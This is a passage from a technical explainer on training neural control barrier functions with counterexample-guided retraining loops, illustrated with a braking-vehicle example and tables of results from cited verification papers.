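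The verifier returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". "Unknown" means that it ran out of time, so the candidate may be valid or invalid. More time may produce an answer if the remaining boxes are merely too large. More time can't settle the third braking rule, because α,β-CROWN accepts only strict inequalities and the lowest rate of b is exactly zero. The verifier would keep splitting the boxes around the vehicle at rest at the wall without ever obtaining a positive bound. With the fifth rule, it could stop as soon as its bounds were accurate to within the margins of 0.05 and 0.1.

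## Retraining on the counterexamples found

When a verifier rejects a barrier function b, it often returns a state where b fails. The designer can add this state to the finite set of training samples and retrain the network. This loop of training and verification is called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis.

Zhang and colleagues build *SEEV* around such a loop. They start with samples spread evenly over the state space and train b on them. After each epoch (one pass through the data), they check whether b has the right sign on representative samples, and if it does, they run the verifier. If b passes, they stop training. Otherwise they add the counterexample to the data and continue training.

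### What each counterexample changes

Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how badly b violates its conditions at the samples. The loss in *SEEV* is a weighted sum,

λ_c·L_c + λ_f·L_f + λ_B·L_B,

where L_c concerns containment, L_f concerns invariance, and L_B keeps down the number of flat pieces on the boundary.

A containment counterexample joins the unsafe samples and raises

L_c = a₁·(average of max(0, ε − b(x)) over initial samples) + a₂·(average of max(0, ε + b(x)) over unsafe samples).

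The first average pushes b above ε in the initial set, and the second pushes it below −ε in the unsafe region. ε is a small positive number rather than zero because a boundary search returns states where b is exactly zero. For example, the first braking rule, b(x) = 1 − x₁ − x₂, failed at (3, −2), two metres beyond the wall. With ε = 0, this state would add nothing to the loss, so retraining on it would not change b.

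An invariance counterexample acts through L_f. For each sample, training solves a small optimisation problem for a control u and a shortfall r ≥ 0:

minimise ‖u − μ(x)‖², with a large penalty on r, subject to W̄(S)ᵀ(f(x) + g(x)u) + r ≥ 0.

The loss is then L_f = ‖u − μ(x)‖² + r, where μ is a nominal policy. The problem as printed omits the control limits, but they must be included for r to measure the braking that real brakes cannot provide.

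With the limits included, training on a single counterexample can repair the braking vehicle's rule. Let b(x) = 1 − x₁ − k·max(0, x₂). Training chooses k. The second braking rule has k = 1 and fails at (−1, 2). Full braking there makes b change at the rate k − 2, so r = 2 − k. Training lowers r by raising k until k reaches 2, which gives the third rule. If training also requires b to rise at a rate of at least 0.1, k ends at 2.1, the slope in the fifth rule.

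Minimizing the other part of L_f, ‖u − μ(x)‖², increases k further. If μ coasts, the vehicle at top speed has to brake at 1 m/s² when k = 2 but only at 0.5 m/s² when k = 4, so the larger k has a lower loss. The larger k also requires twice the distance from the wall, which makes D smaller.

Hinge counterexamples are harder to use because the loss is computed from a single slope, but several slopes meet at a hinge. At the top of the diamond, using the slope of either side gives r = 0 under unlimited control, so the counterexample has no effect on training through r. Using the average of the two slopes, (0, −1), gives r = 5. Training software happens to use this average at the exact corner, but a rounding error that moves the state slightly to one side makes r zero again.

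A designer who repairs a formula by hand goes through the same loop.

| Braking rule | Check that rejected it | State found | Change made |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: 1 − x₁ − x₂ | Containment | (3, −2) | Count only forward speed |
| Second: 1 − x₁ − max(0, x₂) | Invariance | (−1, 2) | Double the distance for each speed |
| Third: 1 − x₁ − 2·max(0, x₂) | None if exact, but a solver with a tolerance may reject it | (1, 0), a false counterexample | Add a margin |
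| Fifth: 0.95 − x₁ − 2.1·max(0, x₂ + 0.1) | None | None | None |

The fourth rule, 1 − x₁ − max(0, x₂) − max(0, x₂ − 1), is another repair of the second, with two neurons.

*SEEV* draws its safe samples from the initial set. *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Robust Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) instead sorts the counterexamples themselves, adding containment violations to the unsafe samples and all others to the safe samples. Here "safe" can only mean that the state is in C. A vehicle half a metre from the wall at 2 m/s is in C, but no valid D contains it, so no valid b could satisfy a loss that required b ≥ 0 there.

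### Zero loss and endless rounds

The second braking rule fails at every speed above 1 m/s, but if no training sample exceeds that speed, r = 0 at every sample. Wang, Knoedler and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions*, warn that a network with zero loss on its samples may violate the invariance condition almost everywhere else.

Adding a counterexample fills one gap in the data, but retraining also moves the boundary. When k rises from 1 to 2, b at the old counterexample (−1, 2) falls from 0 to −2, and the boundary at top speed moves to (−3, 2). Here the repair also works at the new boundary because the whole forward piece has one slope. In a larger network, the new boundary may run through pieces whose slopes no sample has tested, and the next search may find another violation there.

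The network may also be unable to satisfy the conditions at all the samples at once. Suppose the initial set contains the state (−2.5, 2), where the vehicle is 3.5 metres from the wall at top speed. With one neuron, b ≥ 0 at this state requires k ≤ 1.75, but invariance requires k ≥ 2. During training, k moves back and forth or settles between the two values, and the verifier rejects every result. The vehicle can still avoid the wall from this state, since it needs only 2 metres to stop. The fourth rule gives b = 0.5 there, so adding one neuron resolves the conflict. The designer cannot tell from the rejections alone whether the network is too small, the training too short, or the task impossible.

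Practical loops therefore limit the time or the number of rounds. The 2025 discrete-time method stops after a set time and reports failure. Cao and colleagues allowed ten rounds when they trained networks as certificates that stochastic discrete-time systems reach a target safely with a given probability. The loop failed on two of their three examples, although semidefinite programming (the convex optimisation behind sum-of-squares searches) found polynomial certificates for both within seconds. Their networks had only two hidden layers of four or eight neurons, and they chose the limit of ten for demonstration, so more rounds or neurons might have helped.

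### A test with and without counterexamples

Zhang and colleagues tested the loop on the Darboux system and the eight-dimensional hi-ord₈. They trained networks with two or four layers of 8 or 16 neurons, three times each from different random starts, for at most 50 epochs. The table shows how many of the three runs produced a verified network.

| System | Layers × neurons | Without counterexamples | With counterexamples |
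|---|---|---|---|
| Darboux | 2 × 8 | 0 | 3 |
| Darboux | 2 × 16 | 0 | 1 |
| Darboux | 4 × 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Darboux | 4 × 16 | 0 | 2 |
| hi-ord₈ | 2 × 8 | 1 | 1 |
| hi-ord₈ | 2 × 16 | 0 | 2 |
| hi-ord₈ | 4 × 8 | 0 | 0 |
| hi-ord₈ | 4 × 16 | 0 | 2 |

In total, 12 of 24 runs succeeded within the limit with counterexamples, compared with 1 of 24 without. The difference is large even for so few runs, but half of the runs with counterexamples still failed. The fastest success took 10 epochs. Neither system has a control input, so the test doesn't show how well retraining works when the network must also allow for a suitable control.

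### A critic that climbs along the boundary

Exact verification after each failed attempt can be slow. *Safe Control Under Input Limits with Neural Control Barrier Functions* (Liu, Liu and Dolan, 2022) uses a falsifier instead. Its learner and critic work on the min–max problem from the invariance search. The critic searches for boundary states where b falls fastest even under the best permitted control, and the learner changes the network to reduce the fall at those states.

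The critic starts each round with 500 boundary states, half new and half left over from the previous round. To find a new one, it picks a point inside D and a second point nearby, and checks whether the line between them crosses the boundary. It then takes 20 gradient steps from each state towards worse violations. Each step follows the boundary, and a correction afterwards removes any drift. The learner trains on the worst states found and gives the most weight to the most severe.

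Training on many states at once reduces what Liu and colleagues call deadlock, in which an improvement at one counterexample creates a violation at another. Training did not finish with a batch of one state. It took 2.5 hours with ten states and 1.9 hours with 50 or 100, but 11 hours with 500 because finding so many boundary states is slow.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated quadcopter balancing a pendulum, a system with ten state variables and four controls. A permitted control could keep the system in D at 99.00 per cent of sampled boundary states, compared with 78.68 per cent for a barrier function designed by hand. The other one per cent of states sampled for D may include some where the system leaves D, and the worst violation that a longer search found was still large. The researchers say they gave up formal guarantees to handle more dimensions, so D is a good candidate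 for verification but has not been verified.

### Training on boxes instead of single states

Wang and colleagues run a branch-and-bound verifier every 20 epochs during training. If a box is still undecided at the minimum size, they add its centre to the training data. One round can therefore add states from every undecided part of the state space.

Some of these centres are not real counterexamples, since an undecided box may be valid. Retraining on them can still help if the loss includes a margin, because the margin makes the boxes easier to verify. Wang and colleagues use a margin λ of 0.05 and note that the margin makes D smaller.

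The test system was a pendulum with a motor, and b was a tanh network with 36 neurons. After 200 epochs of training on fixed data, a dense grid of test states still contained violations. The verifier was then switched on, and the network passed after 240 epochs.

| Method | Total time (s) | Time per counterexample (s) | Test states in violation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch-and-bound in the loop | 1,214 | 0.004 | 0% | Verified |
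| Satisfiability solver in the loop | 5,312 | 1.34 | 0.77% | Not verified after 100 rounds |
| Training on a million fixed samples | 585 | None generated | 0.0013% | No verification |

In the last row, the low rate still amounts to about 13 failures among the million test states.

Wang and colleagues check more than a boundary search does, because they require ḃ ≥ −γb at every state in C, including states outside D, where b* cannot meet this condition. A retraining loop whose verifier checks this condition may therefore keep retraining a function even though its set D is already forward-invariant.

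*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) removes the separate verifier. It computes the loss over whole sets of states instead of samples, and proves that the certificate is valid once training converges. Most of its benchmarks needed only a few epochs, while FOSSIL, an established tool that alternates between training and verification, often needed many rounds of up to 1,000 epochs each. The paper calls this comparison ill-defined because an epoch of set-based training is a different computation. Training is not certain to converge. Polynomial and more complicated dynamics required deeper networks, and success depended on the settings.

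### Training for a boundary with fewer pieces

Zhang and colleagues add the term L_B to shorten the verifier's list of boundary pieces. This term penalises differences between the activation patterns of samples near the boundary.

A neuron switches abruptly between on and off, which leaves gradient descent no slope to follow. L_B replaces the jump with the smooth function 1/(1 + e^(−kz)), where z is the neuron's input and k sets the steepness. With k = 4, an input of 0.5 gives 0.88 and an input of −0.5 gives 0.12. Two samples with these inputs lie on opposite sides of the neuron's kink at z = 0, and they add the square of their difference, 0.76² ≈ 0.58, to the penalty. Training can reduce this penalty by moving the kink away from the boundary.

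The method sorts the boundary samples into clusters, and the penalty compares only samples in the same cluster. Comparing all the samples would favour a single flat piece, which cannot enclose an obstacle. The drone and spacecraft experiments both use five clusters. The table shows the number of boundary pieces for the spacecraft networks at different weights λ_B.

| Layers × neurons | No penalty | λ_B = 1 | λ_B = 10 | λ_B = 50 |
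|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 8 | 2,868 | 2,753 | 1,559 | 418 |
| 4 × 8 | 6,371 | 6,218 | 3,055 | 627 |
| 2 × 16 | Timed out | 204,175 | 68,783 | 13,930 |

For the network with four layers of eight neurons, the strongest penalty removed about 90 per cent of the pieces. The paper's text gives the starting number as 6,218, which its table lists for λ_B = 1. Zhang and colleagues found that coverage, the share of the safe region that lies in D, was 98.64 per cent with or without the penalty.

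However, coverage is a weak test for the spacecraft because the obstacle, a ball of radius 0.25 in a cube ten units wide, takes up less than 0.01 per cent of the positions. D can therefore cover nearly everything even if its boundary fits the obstacle badly. The drone results are more mixed. In one network, the strongest penalty cut the number of pieces from 40 to 13 but lowered coverage from 92 to about 86 per cent. In the three others, coverage rose slightly.

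### Easy to verify or large enough to use

A larger D lets the machine operate in more states. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* describes two possible goals for a designer: making D contain a given initial set, or maximizing D's volume inside C. The first may be enough for a machine with one task, while the second suits a safety filter that has to work with many policies.

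The braking rules show what can be lost in exchange for easier verification. The table compares them over positions from −5 to 1 and speeds from −2 to 2, a part of C with an area of 24.

| Function | Shape of the boundary | Area of C left out of D | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| b* | Partly curved | 1.33 | 94.4% |
| Fourth rule | Three flat pieces | 2.5 | 89.6% |
| Third rule | Two flat pieces | 4 | 83.3% |
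| Fifth rule | Two flat pieces, with margins | 4.83 | 79.9% |

No valid D can cover more than b*. The fifth rule is the only one of the four that a solver with a tolerance can confirm, and it leaves out 3.6 times as much as necessary. The percentages depend on the box. If positions ran from −59 to 1, b* would cover 99.4 per cent and the fifth rule 98.0 per cent, which hides most of the difference. If the largest invariant set is known, the designer can compare D with it instead. Liu and colleagues did this for a cart with a pole and found that their learned set had 95 per cent of the largest possible volume.

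A large set is useful only if it is invariant. In the quadcopter test, the hand-designed set had about 54 times the volume of the learned one, but more than a fifth of its sampled boundary states failed the invariance check. A set that is too small can also limit performance. Wang and colleagues used a learned barrier function as a safety filter while a simulated robot learned to navigate by trial and error. No run with the filter hit an obstacle, but the robot's average reward levelled off below what it reached without the filter. They attributed this to the set D being smaller than it could have been.

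Training can also shrink D until it is useless. The function b(x) = −1 makes D empty, yet most of the *SEEV* loss is then zero, because b has zero slope, which leaves no shortfall for L_f to penalize, and no sample is near a boundary. Only the average over initial samples in L_c penalizes this function. In the spacecraft experiments, all three runs failed when λ_c was 1 or 10, and all three succeeded when it was 100 or 200.

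A tiny D is harder to notice than an empty one. For the braking vehicle, let

b(x) = 0.01 − |x₁ + 2| − |x₂|.

D is a diamond around the state of rest at x₁ = −2. On each side, some permitted control makes b rise at a rate of at least 0.99, almost ten times the margin of the fifth rule. At the corners, the vehicle can stand still or slow down. D passes both searches, but it keeps the vehicle within a centimetre of that position.

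Liu and colleagues guard against an empty set through the form of the function. In its simplest version, and in the notation used here, it is

h(x) − (N(x) − N(x_e))²,

where N is the network and x_e is a state that D should contain. The squared term is never negative, so D lies inside C and needs no containment search. At x_e the term is zero, so x_e is always in D. The exact braking function has this form, with N(x) = max(0, x₂)/√2 and any x_e at rest in front of the wall. But the set may still shrink to a small patch around x_e, so they add a loss term that rewards sampled states for being inside. At its highest weight, it made the quadcopter's D about 3.3 times as large.

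Random sampling can measure the size of D, but it takes many samples in high dimensions. Without the extra term, the quadcopter's D filled only 0.0057 per cent of the domain. Liu and colleagues used 2.5 million samples, of which about 143 would have fallen inside D. With 10,000 samples, the expected number inside is less than one, so D could easily look empty.

A more direct test is to evaluate b at each state the machine has to use, or to minimise b over the whole initial set and require the minimum to be nonnegative. For example, if the vehicle must be able to move toward the wall at top speed from five metres away, the designer can check the state (−4, 2), where b is 0.54 under the fifth rule and −3.99 under the tiny diamond.
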